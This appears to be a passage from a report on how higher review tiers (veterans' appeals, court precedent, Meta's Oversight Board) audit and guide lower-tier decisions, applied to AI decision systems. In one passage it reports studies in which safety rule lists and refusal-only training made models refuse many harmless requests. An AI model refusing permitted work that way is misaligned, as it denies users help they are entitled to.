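| Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims | Appeal | Fiscal 2020–2022 | Remanded about 80% |
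| Board's quality office | Random draw | Fiscal 2024 | Found errors in at most 4.4% |

The last figure comes from 159 errors in 3,598 decisions, and it would be lower if some decisions contained more than one error. It suggests an improvement on the 8.1% error rate for the newer procedure in fiscal 2022, but the attorneys may have become more lenient, which would also lower the error rate.

The court's remand rate would be a useful outside check, but in May 2026 Hennings still relied on GAO's figure of about 80% for 2020 to 2022. Hennings adds that the court's heavy use of remands has not changed much in nearly two decades. The Board's own figure of 66% doesn't measure the claims office's accuracy either, because veterans choose which decisions to appeal and can often add new evidence.

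### Building an audit for AI decisions

Random checks suit AI systems well because the sample doesn't need to grow with the number of decisions. If a share e of decisions is wrong and reviewers check n of them, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(e(1 − e)/n)

For the Board's 1,779 drafts and an error rate of 8.1%, the margin of error is about 1.3 percentage points. It would be almost the same if the sample came from 10 million decisions. So a company can estimate the error rate of a very large system with a small team if it draws the sample at random.

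In fiscal 2022, attorneys at the Board of Veterans' Appeals found 144 of an estimated 1,900 faulty drafts, so even correcting all 144 perfectly would have fixed fewer than 8% of the total. Most of the benefit of random checks has to come from finding out why errors happen and preventing them in later cases. This should be easier with AI than with judges, because a company can change one model or instruction and affect every later decision.

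A simple random sample spends much of the reviewers' time on routine cases. Ho and colleagues suggest stratified sampling, in which reviewers check more cases from groups where they expect problems. The company then has to weight each group's error rate by its share of all decisions. Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 large refunds and 9,000 small ones. Reviewers check 300 large refunds and find 60 wrong (20%), then check 200 small ones and find 4 wrong (2%). The error rate in the sample is 12.8%, but the estimate for all 10,000 decisions is 3.8%, because most refunds are small.

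The auditors also need to apply the same standard as the higher tier. A company can test this by giving its most senior reviewers 200 decisions that the auditors passed and 200 random decisions that nobody audited, without saying which are which. If the senior reviewers would change 20 decisions in each group, the audit is missing the errors they care about, as the Board's audit seems to have done. If they would change 20 unaudited decisions but only 4 audited ones, the auditors are catching about four-fifths of those errors. Unlike a comparison of appeals, this test doesn't depend on which customers complain.

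Independence is harder to arrange. The team that built an AI system knows the most about how it fails but also has the most to lose from a bad score. Outsiders have less reason to be lenient but may misunderstand the work. One compromise is to let the team audit its own system while an outside reviewer rechecks a random part of the sample, including decisions the team passed. The reviewer should report to someone whose budget and bonus don't depend on the result, and the team should need the reviewer's agreement to change the definition of an error.

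Finally, the audit has to be able to change a decision. The Board let judges overrule its attorneys partly to protect judicial independence, a reason that doesn't apply to an AI system. When an auditor finds an error before a decision takes effect, the company can hold the decision until someone fixes the error or a more senior reviewer rejects the finding. Urgent cases may not be able to wait, in which case the company would have to correct the decision afterwards. Either way, it should compare the audited draft with the decision the customer finally received to check that someone actually fixed the error.

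## How rulings at the top change decisions below

A ruling that clarifies a policy can be worth far more than one that corrects a single case, but only if the lower tier applies the clarification to later cases.

Lawyers call the practice of following earlier rulings stare decisis. As Kastellec explains, a US federal court must follow the courts above it. A panel of a court of appeals must also follow earlier rulings from its own circuit, but a district judge does not have to follow other district judges' rulings.

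In 1995 Lewis Kornhauser argued that it makes sense for trial judges to follow appeals courts even if all judges want the same thing. Appeals judges spend more time on each question, so they are more likely to get it right. Suppose trial judges answer a legal question correctly 80% of the time and an appeals court 95% of the time. A trial judge who follows the appeals court is right 95% of the time and saves some work. One who copies another trial judge is right 80% of the time, and the appeals court loses an independent opinion it could have learned from. Appeals judges should usually follow their own court's rulings, because reopening old questions takes time away from new ones.

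By the same reasoning, an AI system that looks up past decisions should follow only those that a higher tier has reviewed, because following its own unreviewed decisions would just be copying itself.

### Investigate, or follow the nearest ruling

*A Theory of Rational Jurisprudence* (Baker and Mezzetti, 2010) models how a body of rulings grows. In the model, drivers' behaviour ranges from 0 (fully attentive) to 1 (reckless). A court should allow behaviour below some threshold θ and forbid behaviour above it, but it doesn't know where θ is. In each new case, the court can spend resources on a full investigation, which reveals the right answer, or decide without one, based on how close the case is to earlier ones.

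Suppose cases are scored so that a higher number means worse behaviour, and the higher court has investigated two of them, allowing one at 0.3 and forbidding one at 0.7. A lower court can then allow anything below 0.3, because it is safer than behaviour already allowed, and forbid anything above 0.7, because it is worse than behaviour already forbidden. Only cases between 0.3 and 0.7 are worth escalating.

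The table shows what an investigation is worth if θ is equally likely to be anywhere in the gap. It assumes that 100 more cases will come, spread evenly along the line, and that the court will decide them by nearness.

| Position of the case | Chance that nearness gives the wrong answer | Later errors that an investigation prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 12.5% | 2.2 |
| 0.4 | 25% | 3.8 |
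| 0.5 | 50% | 5.0 |

About 40 of the 100 later cases will fall inside the gap, and deciding them by nearness will get a quarter of them, or 10, wrong. Investigating the case at 0.5 halves the gap and so prevents 5 of those errors. It also prevents half an error, on average, in the case itself, so about 90% of the benefit goes to people in later cases.

Baker and Mezzetti find that the court should read its rulings more broadly as the gap shrinks, because each investigation prevents fewer errors. Suppose an investigation is worthwhile only if it prevents more than two errors, and 100 more cases are always still to come. A case an eighth of the way into the gap is worth investigating when the gap is 0.4 wide, but not when it is 0.2 wide. When the gap is 0.1 wide, even a case in the middle isn't worth investigating, so the court stops learning.

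The law can therefore settle on a wrong rule even though every judge wants the right one. If the last gap runs from 0.5 to 0.6, the court forbids everything above 0.55. If θ is 0.58, the court will forbid harmless behaviour between 0.55 and 0.58 indefinitely. This happens only when the burden of an investigation is large compared with the harm from an error. If the burden is less than half the harm, a case in the middle of the gap is always worth investigating, and the law keeps getting closer to θ.

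The court will also treat some identical cases differently. It might allow behaviour at 0.45 because 0.3 is the nearest ruling, then investigate a case at 0.4, find it unacceptable, and forbid the next case at 0.45. Baker and Mezzetti defend this inconsistency as a drawback that comes with learning, and they add in the published version (Baker and Mezzetti 2012) that it becomes less likely over time. A company could reduce it by reopening earlier decisions that a new ruling contradicts, which is easier with stored AI decisions than with old court cases.

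### Which case to rule on

In this model, the most useful case to escalate is the one the lower court is least sure about. That depends on being able to rank cases in advance from safest to worst. Callander and Clark (2017), in *Precedent and Doctrine in a Complicated World*, drop this assumption. In their model, the right answer follows a jagged random path (a Brownian motion) as the facts change. The path has a general trend, but a small difference in the facts can reverse the answer. Lower courts know the right answer only for cases the higher court has decided, and they reason by analogy from those.

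Under these conditions, the order in which the higher court hears cases can change the rules. Suppose a police search is lawful if its score is above zero, and the higher court has found a score of +2 for facts at 0.3 and −2 for facts at 0.7. Lower courts estimate the scores in between with a straight line. No court yet knows that the true score is −1 at 0.4 and +1 at 0.6, rising where the line falls. If the higher court next hears the case at 0.4, lower courts will estimate a score of −1.3 at 0.5 and find that search unlawful. If it hears the case at 0.6 instead, they will estimate +1.3 and find the same search lawful. Hearing both cases would remove the difference, but after one ruling the higher court may see no reason to hear the other.

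Callander and Clark show that a good choice of case to hear balances how close a call it is against how much it differs from earlier cases. The best case is almost never the closest call or the one least like any earlier case. If the known scores were +3 at 0.3 and −1 at 0.7, the closest call would be at 0.6, where the line between them crosses zero, but the case furthest from both rulings would be at 0.5. This is a reason not to choose cases for rule-making by lowest confidence score alone, since a somewhat clearer case in an area with no rulings may teach the system more.

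### Rigid rules and flexible standards

A higher court also has to decide how much freedom its ruling leaves lower courts. A rule ties the outcome to a few facts that are easy to check, while a standard lets them weigh the circumstances. In Kastellec's example, US courts once looked at all the circumstances of a police interrogation to decide whether a confession was admissible. In *Miranda v. Arizona*, the Supreme Court replaced this standard with a rule that police must warn suspects of their right to remain silent before questioning them.

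Suppose 1,000 customers ask for refunds after the deadline, and 100 of them have a good excuse. A rule that refuses every late request gets 100 decisions wrong. A standard that accepts good excuses does better only if the AI system misjudges fewer than 100 of the requests. The rule is also easier to enforce, because an auditor can check compliance by comparing two dates.

In a 2012 model by Jeffrey Lax, a higher court is more likely to prefer a standard to a rule when lower courts share its aims, when the facts a rule would ignore are fairly easy to see, and when the right answer depends heavily on those facts. Baker and Kim (2012) add that new kinds of facts keep turning up. A higher court may move from a standard to a rule when lower courts apply the standard badly, and later move back. They argue that the US Supreme Court has done this with defendants' right to confront the witnesses against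 them. A company might similarly start with a strict refund rule and relax it once audits show that its model judges excuses well.

### Narrow and broad rulings

A ruling can also be narrow or broad. Suppose a customer missed the refund deadline because they were in hospital for six weeks. A narrow ruling would extend the deadline for hospital stays, while a broad one would extend it for anyone who could not reasonably have acted in time. The narrow ruling gives predictable results for other patients but little help with a customer who was at sea. The broad ruling covers that customer too, but reviewers will apply it in different ways.

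In a 2015 model by Tom Clark, which Kastellec summarises, the higher court rules more narrowly when a case is typical, because a precise ruling will cover many others like it. It also rules more narrowly when it expects to hear more cases in the same area, because it can build the policy piece by piece. So a reviewer with time for only one ruling on late refunds has more reason to state a broad principle.

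Unusual cases are risky to rule on, whether the ruling is narrow or broad. A narrow ruling on the hospital patient affects hardly anyone, while a broad one applies what the reviewer learned from the patient to many customers who merely forgot, though the reviewer may have been thinking mostly of the patient.

Badawi and Baker (2014), in *Appellate Lawmaking in a Judicial Hierarchy*, assume that trial judges who try to follow precedent find distant analogies harder to draw than close ones. According to Kastellec, an appeals court in their model can extend a ruling's reach by adding remarks that the case didn't require. A reviewer could likewise rule on the hospital patient and add a few lines on how the decision would differ for a sailor or a forgetful customer. No one would have fully examined those other cases, but the lower tier would have to guess less about them.

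### Do lower courts follow the rulings?

Lower courts widely comply with the Supreme Court, but they can come to read its rulings differently. In a 2010 study of how the federal courts of appeals treated Supreme Court precedents, Chad Westerland and colleagues found that the more often a circuit had treated a precedent favourably, the more likely its later panels were to do so too. The same held for unfavourable treatment. One explanation is that panels learn from earlier panels, so early reactions to a ruling become entrenched. Another is that a circuit whose judges dislike a ruling will keep treating it unfavourably, even if they learn nothing from earlier panels. Either way, a ruling can end up with more force in one circuit than in another.

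Judges who dislike a precedent can also "distinguish" it by finding a difference in the facts that takes the new case outside it. Gennaioli and Shleifer (2007) modelled this and found that it lets biased judges follow their own preferences but also makes the law more precise, because each distinction brings a new fact into the law. Baker and Mezzetti summarise the result as showing that the gain in precision outweighs the harm from bias on average. A company could get some of this benefit by letting its AI system flag cases where a ruling may not fit and having a person decide whether the difference matters.

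### When the ruling is wrong

Suppose a lower tier gets 100 of 1,000 similar requests wrong. A higher reviewer who is right 95% of the time then issues one ruling that settles all 1,000 requests. The expected number of errors falls to 50, but there is now a 5% chance that every request is decided wrongly.

Errors of this kind should be easy to find, because even a small random sample of those requests would consist almost entirely of mistakes. But the auditors have to judge each case afresh, because if they only check whether the decision follows the ruling, they will find nothing wrong.

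Replacing a ruling can also make lower courts less consistent. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson, each new decision in a line of precedents makes the higher court's meaning clearer, so trial courts' decisions vary less. A higher court that abandons the line loses that clarity, so it may do better to keep a slightly wrong rule that everyone understands.

Old and new rulings can also conflict, as Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, illustrate with lawsuits over trade secrets:

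- Case 1: a competitor could have worked out the secret from the product, and the owner had told outsiders, but the owner had also taken security measures. The owner won.
- Case 2: a competitor could have worked out the secret, and the owner had taken security measures. The defendant had got the secret by deceit. The defendant won.
- Case 3 has all of these facts and is undecided.

The owner won Case 1, and the deceit in Case 3 makes the owner's position stronger than it was there. But the defendant won Case 2, and the defendant's position is also stronger in Case 3 because the owner had told outsiders. Comparing the facts alone therefore can't decide Case 3. Common-law courts resolve such conflicts by following the higher court's more recent decision. An AI system that looks up past decisions could do this only if its records show who made each decision, when, and whether a later ruling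 has replaced it.

### Judges and AI models given the same cases

Two experiments by Eric Posner of the University of Chicago and Shivam Saran compare how closely judges and AI models follow the law. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) reused materials that Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had given to 61 US federal judges. In the case, a passenger badly hurt in a car accident was due $750,000 for pain and similar harm. Kansas law capped such awards at $250,000, while Nebraska had no cap, and the judge had to decide which state's law applied.

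The experiment varied whether the court sat in Wyoming, which has a rule, or South Dakota, which has a standard. Wyoming applies the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both people lived. The experiment also varied where the accident happened and which party seemed more sympathetic, making eight versions. Posner and Saran ran GPT-5 on each version 25 times.

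GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer in all 200 runs, while the judges did so in 52% of cases. Averaged over the versions, judges followed the Wyoming rule about 77% of the time and the South Dakota standard about 45% of the time. The theory of rules and standards predicts a difference in this direction, but the difference is statistically significant in only one of the two analyses.

| Model | Followed the law |
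|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

GPT-4.1 always followed the standard and never followed the rule, apparently because it chose the state where both people lived every time. It would have scored perfectly on a test that covered only South Dakota.

The judges' 52% exaggerates how often they were wrong. They had 50 minutes and no clerks, and Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one right answer, since it lets courts weigh several connections to each state. The judges also applied the cap less often than the law required, in 31% of cases rather than 46%, perhaps because they thought it unjust to a badly injured person. They took part in 2017 and 2018, and in 2019 the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap, but because it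 violated the right to a jury trial.

The earlier experiment, *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran 2026), tested precedent more directly. It gave GPT-4o an appeal that Spamann and Lars Klöhn had given to 31 federal judges. A military commander had been convicted of aiding war crimes, and the question was whether his help had to be specifically directed at the crimes. Some versions included a precedent that supported the conviction, and others included one that supported reversing it. The versions also varied whether the commander was remorseful or defiant, which should have made no legal difference.

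| The precedent supported | GPT-4o upheld the conviction | Judges upheld it |
|---|---|---|
| Upholding the conviction | 98% | About 65% |
| Reversing it | About 76% | About 86% |

The precedent shifted GPT-4o's decisions toward the outcome it supported, but had no significant effect on the judges, who were instead harder on the defiant commander. Even so, GPT-4o upheld about three-quarters of the convictions that it should have reversed under the precedent. It may have learned that appeals courts usually uphold convictions. It also worked from summaries, because the full documents were too long for it. Most of the newer models that Posner and Saran tried also followed the precedent.

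Law students in an earlier version of the experiment behaved much like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran conclude that the judges were probably the better decision-makers, since few people would prefer students to judges. This conclusion seems hasty. Experienced judges may know when a rule would cause injustice, but the commander's remorse was not a good reason to ignore a precedent.

A company usually wants its lower tier to follow rulings, so the newer models' literal obedience is mostly an advantage. But a system that always complies gives the higher tier no sign that a ruling is bad. Judges give such a sign when many of them avoid a damages cap, which is some evidence against the cap. An AI system could supply similar evidence by following the ruling but reporting when the result looks unfair.

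### Case law for AI models

The experiments gave the model the law as text, but a developer can also try to build past rulings into the model itself. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares legal theory with alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. A language model extends patterns in its training data, much as judges extend the pattern of past cases to new ones. Both need guidance when those patterns support more than one answer.

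Caputo compares two approaches to alignment to two theories of law. In Constitutional AI, developers train a model on a written list of principles, which resembles Ronald Dworkin's view that judges should look for the principles behind past decisions. Case-based alignment uses collections of judged examples, such as the case repositories Feng and colleagues proposed in 2023. This approach is closer to Cass Sunstein's view that judges reason by analogy and can agree on a result without agreeing on a theory. For example, three refund reviewers might approve the hospital patient's request for different reasons, and the company could store the decision without settling which reason was best.

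The comparison between precedent and training data has limits. A court ruling has a known author, a date and stated reasons, and a later court can overrule it. Training blends millions of examples, so a developer can't easily find or remove the effect of one bad example.

When a higher tier issues rulings, as Meta's Oversight Board does for social media posts, it can pass them down to an AI system by changing the system's written policy, having the system look up similar past cases, or retraining it.

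### Changing the written policy

A written policy is the quickest to change, and people can read it. The results for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro suggest that strong models can apply a legal doctrine reliably when given its text. But those models answered one question, while a company's policy might contain hundreds of rulings.

*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models by giving them long lists of detailed safety rules and telling them to reason through the relevant ones before answering. The rules made all three models less helpful with harmless requests and did not consistently reduce harmful answers. A short set of principles with example cases prevented harmful answers better. These models are much weaker than current ones, so the result may not hold for a strong model. Still, it is a reason to check, whenever reviewers add a ruling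 to a policy, that the system hasn't become worse at applying the rest.

### Looking up similar past cases

A system can instead search a store of past decisions and show the model the most similar ones. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) compared this with written guidelines. The tasks were to predict whether three Reddit communities would keep or remove a comment, and to rate how toxic posts would seem to two groups of people. The system found 15 similar past cases, asked a language model whether each one applied, and then used a fixed procedure to derive the decision from the cases that applied.

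Past cases beat written guidelines by 20.8 to 32.9 percentage points in four of the five groups. In the fifth, the Reddit community AmItheAsshole, the difference was not significant. People who used the same method improved by 16.0 to 23.3 points in the same four groups. People who saw the past cases but could decide as they liked did no better in those groups than people with guidelines. The gain came from making precedents binding, though Chen and Zhang did not test the non-binding version with AI.

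Accuracy here meant agreement with each group's own judgments, and a group's past judgments are good evidence of those. The results therefore show that precedents make decisions more consistent with a community's views, but not that the decisions are better by some outside standard.

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, tested what happens when stored decisions are wrong. They wrote 65 borderline requests under nine companies' and agencies' policies and showed each one to AI models alongside three near-copies. In one request, an Airbnb guest wants a refund because the hot water runs out after ten minutes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund in three of six tries when given no past cases. It never approved the refund when shown three weak requests marked as denied, but did so every time when the same three were marked as approved.

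Across all the requests, changing the recorded decisions from denial to approval raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39.1 points. A warning that past decisions might be wrong reduced the effect to 21.8 points. Yao and colleagues also let a keyword search choose the recorded decisions from a store of 780 cases. Reversing every decision in the store moved DeepSeek's approval rate 24.9 points towards the reversed decisions. Mistakes that enter such a store can therefore spread to later decisions, which supports Kornhauser's advice against following unreviewed decisions.

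Four of the seven models followed the recorded decisions. The other three, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, showed no such tendency, but past cases affected them in another way. When the recorded decisions were hidden, all six Claude and GPT models approved 13 to 41 points fewer requests next to strong past cases than next to weak ones. For example, a guest who had only ten minutes of hot water may seem to have a weaker complaint when the past case involves a guest who had no water at all.

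Retrieved past cases, even with the intended decisions, made Opus and Sol agree with human annotators less often than when they saw no past cases, by 19.7 and 15.4 points respectively. But most of the requests were close calls that the policy did not directly decide, so the annotators' answers were open to dispute. The stored cases were also mostly clear approvals or denials, whereas a higher tier would mainly rule on close calls. And the models had instructions to apply the written policy, not to treat past decisions as binding.

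Chen and Zhang's method might avoid the contrast effect, because the model considers one past case at a time and doesn't make the final decision. Nobody has yet tested this with Yao and colleagues' materials. Until someone does, a company should compare its system's accuracy with and without past cases before relying on them.

### Retraining the model

Retraining changes the model itself, so the system doesn't have to find the right case each time. Jin and colleagues trained two small models to reason about harmful requests, using reasoning generated either from detailed rules or from brief principles and example cases. Models trained with the cases were better at avoiding harmful answers, resisting attempts to trick them, and helping with harmless requests. Training the models only to refuse also made them safer, but they then refused many harmless requests.

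This is evidence that cases can be good teaching material, but it doesn't show that a single new ruling will reliably change the decisions it should. Retraining is also the hardest of the three methods to reverse, because a company can delete a sentence from a policy or a case from a store but can't simply delete a lesson from a model. Retraining probably suits rulings that have already held up for a while in the written policy.

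Whichever method a company uses, it can measure a ruling's effect by running the old and new versions of the system on the same past cases. Suppose a ruling on hospital stays should change 40 of 2,000 old refund decisions. If the new version changes 38 of those and 3 others, the ruling has worked roughly as intended. If it changes all 40 but also 150 requests from customers who never mentioned a hospital, the system is applying the ruling too broadly, and a reviewer should look at some of the 150 before the company puts the new version into use.

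## Meta's Oversight Board and appeals against content moderation

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, often uses software to decide whether to remove posts. Users can appeal when Meta removes a post or refuses to remove one, and a few of these disputes reach the Oversight Board, a kind of supreme court of 21 outside experts that Meta set up in 2020. The Board chooses its own cases, and some of its rulings have changed how Meta's automated systems treat later posts.

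### The path of one post

In November 2025, a Facebook user posted a deepfake video, apparently made with AI, in which a local councillor in Scotland seemed to excuse rape by refugees. According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Oversight Board Orders Facebook Deepfakes Removed* (2026), the councillor and one other person reported it, but Meta's systems did not prioritise it for human review, and it stayed up. Both people then appealed to Meta. In September 2026, ten months after the user posted the video, the Oversight Board ruled in *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) that Meta must remove it because it contained hate speech against refugees.

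Few disputes reach the Oversight Board. Meta uses classifiers, programs that predict whether a post breaks a rule. Depending on the classifier's confidence, Meta does nothing, sends the post to a human reviewer or removes it automatically. The Board has asked Meta to publish the confidence thresholds for these actions, but Meta has not fully done so, according to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board's review of its first five years.

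A user who disagrees with the result has to appeal to Meta before going to the Board. At the Board's suggestion, Meta now lets people explain their post when they appeal, for example by saying that it was satire. In February 2024, 80% of those appealing against removals for hateful conduct gave an explanation. This gives the reviewer context that the classifier may not have had, much as a patient's appeal can add a fact missing from the file.

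People who have exhausted Meta's appeals can turn to the Oversight Board, and Meta can also refer cases itself, according to the Board's *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024). Five members consider each case the Board selects, at least one of them from the region concerned. They assess whether Meta's decision was consistent with its policies, values and human rights commitments. A majority of the whole Board must approve their draft decision.

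### One decision for every 8,600 appeals

The Oversight Board's latest annual figures, for 2024, come from its *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025). The estimate of wrong removals is Meta's own, reported by Nightingale in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*. The figures cover different periods, so the table gives only a rough idea of how quickly the numbers shrink.

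| Stage | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Posts wrongly removed from Facebook and Instagram | Third quarter of 2025 | About 52.7 million |
| Appeals to Meta against hateful-conduct removals | February 2024 | Over 7 million |
| Appeals to the Board | 2024 | 558,227 |
| Cases Meta referred to the Board | 2024 | 8 |
| Decisions by the Board | 2024 | 65 |

The Board issued one decision for about every 8,600 appeals, while the US Supreme Court grants about one petition in 59. Appeals to the Board rose by 33% from 2023 to 2024.

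Meta describes its error rate as very low. According to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content that people produced. This measure divides the mistakes by everything people posted, most of which nobody would think of removing, so it doesn't show what share of removals were mistakes. If a company wrongly removes 50 million of 200 billion posts, its error rate by this measure is 0.025%, whether it removed 100 million posts in total, half of them by mistake, or a billion, 5% of them by mistake. The measure also ignores harmful posts that the company wrongly left up, such as the councillor's deepfake.

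### Cases in which Meta changes its mind

Of the Board's 65 decisions in 2024, 32 were standard, 31 were summary and 2 were expedited. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* explains that the Board issues a summary decision when Meta reverses itself after the Board has selected the case. In a 2026 summary decision, Meta had removed an educational Instagram video about the anatomy of the vulva. When the Board raised the user's appeal with Meta, the company restored the video with a warning screen.

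The annual report gives no overall reversal rate. Counting only the summary decisions, Meta later judged its original decision wrong in at least 48% of the cases decided. The overall reversal rate is higher because the Board also overturned Meta in some of the standard decisions.

In the cases that led to summary decisions, Meta's own staff saw the mistake once they looked more closely, so the question wasn't too hard for the lower tier. The earlier stages, including Meta's appeals process, had still failed to correct it. Appeals that the Board doesn't pick never get that closer look. If 1% of them contained a mistake this obvious, there would have been about 5,600 such posts in 2024, or 180 for each summary decision.

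The real share could be much higher or lower. Applying the 48% to all appeals would give about 266,000 mistakes, but the Board doesn't choose cases at random. Meta may also sometimes give in when it wasn't clearly wrong, as insurers may do. Standard decisions come with policy recommendations that Meta has to answer in public, and conceding early might let it avoid them.

To narrow the range, Meta's specialists would have to recheck a random sample of the appeals the Board turned down, much as the inspectors did with insurance denials.

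### What the Board looks for

The Oversight Board's *Overarching Criteria for Case Selection* (2024) commits the Board to choosing cases that raise important issues and can serve as precedents. The cases should matter to public debate, affect many people and come from a range of regions and languages. The criteria do not include how likely Meta is to have been wrong, and they include harm to the individual user only indirectly. The break-even rule for correcting errors depends mainly on that likelihood and that harm, so under its stated criteria the Board selects cases almost entirely to set rules.

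The Board's priorities have also moved slightly further in that direction. Its 2022 list included "treating users fairly", which covered notice, penalties and the handling of appeals. The current list, in its *Strategic Priorities*, has no such heading. It begins with automation and AI and now includes the interests of young people.

In practice the Board does both jobs, since nearly half of its decisions in 2024 dealt with errors that Meta admitted. These decisions resemble the Supreme Court's summary reversals. But if the aim were to fix as many errors as possible, 31 a year would be a very poor result.

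Selecting cases for diversity partly makes up for differences in who appeals, a problem that also arose with insurance denials. The courts' criteria don't do this. In 2024, 33% of appeals came from the United States and Canada, 7% from Central and South Asia and 3% from sub-Saharan Africa. If the Board had drawn its 65 cases at random, it would have heard about 21 from the United States and Canada and 2 from sub-Saharan Africa. Selecting for diversity can't help with posts that nobody appealed. Meta could refer some of those, but its eight referrals in 2024 were too few to make much difference.

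Scholars disagree about what the Board should do. According to *The Meta Oversight Board’s Human Rights Future*, some see it mainly as a way for individuals to get a remedy, while others stress its role in negotiating the rules for online speech.

### From a ruling to later posts

Meta must carry out the Board's ruling on the post itself unless doing so could break the law. It also applies the ruling to identical content with "parallel context" when this is technically and operationally possible. Context matters because a journalist might share the councillor's deepfake to expose it as a fake. Matching software would detect the same video, but the reason for removing it might not apply.

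The Board's decisions have less force as precedent than court decisions do. Facebook's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019) states that the Board's panels are generally expected to defer to its past decisions, but Meta's duty to apply a decision extends only to identical posts. To change how Meta treats similar posts, the Board relies on recommendations, which Meta must answer within 60 days but doesn't have to follow.

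According to the five-year review, Meta has implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* has a table of their status in August 2025 that is less favorable to Meta.

| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published evidence shows full implementation | 60 | 19% |
| Published evidence shows partial implementation | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
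| Meta says it has done this or already did, without published evidence | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined | 46 | 15% |
| Meta left out or reframed the recommendation | 26 | 8% |

A figure near 75% must include unfinished work and changes that Meta has not documented. Meta's own figure of 80% also includes recommendations that the company has only promised to explore. Published evidence showed at least partial implementation for 34% of recommendations.

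In 2021, the Board found that Instagram's automated systems were removing breast cancer awareness images because they failed to take account of the text on the images. Meta responded to the Board's recommendation with a new classifier for health content. Over 28 days in 2023, the classifier sent an extra 1,000 breast cancer posts to human reviewers instead of removing them. At that rate, the ruling leads to about 13,000 more human reviews a year.

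The ruling therefore changed an escalation rule. The figure doesn't show how many of the 1,000 posts the reviewers restored, or how many the classifier still missed. The Board has since dealt with more breast cancer content and is still pressing Meta to improve.

Another ruling concerned Meta's store of banned images and videos. When a human reviewer decides that an image breaks the rules, Meta can add it to this store, and software then removes every copy anyone posts. In 2022, the Board found that Meta had mistakenly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia. One reviewer's error can spread this way to thousands or even millions of posts, just as a wrong precedent spreads when every lower court follows it.

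The Board recommended that Meta recheck stored items when many users appeal successfully against their removal. Meta has since set up a team to manage the store and introduced a system that detects sudden spikes in harmless content. A company that stores past AI decisions could also use successful appeals to choose which decisions to recheck. One successful appeal may be an exception, but 50 against the same stored decision suggest that it is wrong.

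The effect of broader rule changes is harder to measure. Meta used to remove many posts that used the Arabic word "shaheed" (often translated as "martyr") to refer to people it had designated as dangerous. After it relaxed the rule on the Board's advice, the number of widely viewed posts containing the word rose by 19.5%. But the figure compares two periods about half a year apart, and events in the Middle East could also have changed how often people used the word.

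### Europe's dispute bodies

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. *The Role of Quasi-Judicial Oversight in Global Tech Platform Governance* (Chu, 2026) compares these bodies with the Oversight Board. The certified bodies hear individual complaints without selecting the important ones, so they offer something much closer to an appeal of right.

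One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. Its *Transparency Report* (2025) counts more than 1,500 decisions in its first ten months, over 20 times as many as the Board made in all of 2024. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, over half of them eligible. The centre was receiving nine times as many eligible disputes a month at the end of that year as at the start.

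In the first period, the centre overturned the platform in more than three-quarters of its decisions. These included cases where the centre ruled for the user by default because the platform never sent the disputed content. In the later period, when the centre could see the content, it disagreed with the platform in 59% of cases, and in 52% of those where the platform had removed the content. Users chose which decisions to dispute, so even these lower figures don't measure how often platforms are wrong.

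Ruling against a platform that withholds the content resembles Cameron and Kornhauser's rule of deciding against the party that knows the truth. In their model, the rule works because losing by default harms that party. Here the harm may be very small, because the centre's decisions don't bind the platform. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, by the end of August 2025 TikTok had told the centre whether it would carry out 20 decisions against it, and had agreed to carry out half. YouTube had sent no content, and the centre had decided only 29 of more than 340 eligible YouTube disputes.

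The Board has binding power over very few posts, while the European bodies can reach many posts but can't force a change. A company designing its own appeals could combine binding power with broad reach. An inexpensive tier would hear every complaint and have the power to correct the decision, and a small board would use that tier's records to identify recurring questions.

### Criticisms and replies

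After five years, "few are satisfied with the result", according to Platformer's *Oversight Board*. The most obvious complaint is that 65 decisions a year are very few compared with tens of millions of mistakes. The best reply is that a recommendation can affect far more people than a ruling on one post. On the Board's advice, Meta began in 2025 to let people avoid a penalty for a first minor violation by completing a short course. Nearly 3 million people started the course within three months, and more than 80% finished it. This is a good defence of the Board's role in making rules, but it doesn't help users whose appeals went unheard.

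Critics also point out that the Board depends on Meta. Meta funds it through a trust and can't take back what it has paid in, even if it dislikes a ruling. In 2024 Meta added $30 million, enough to fund the Board through 2027. The Board will soon need more, but Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* notes that no other company has publicly shown interest in working with it. The Board also relies on Meta for information, and it admits that it never gets as much access or influence as it would like. However, Meta has kept its promise to carry out the binding rulings, and the Board demands proof before it counts a recommendation as implemented.

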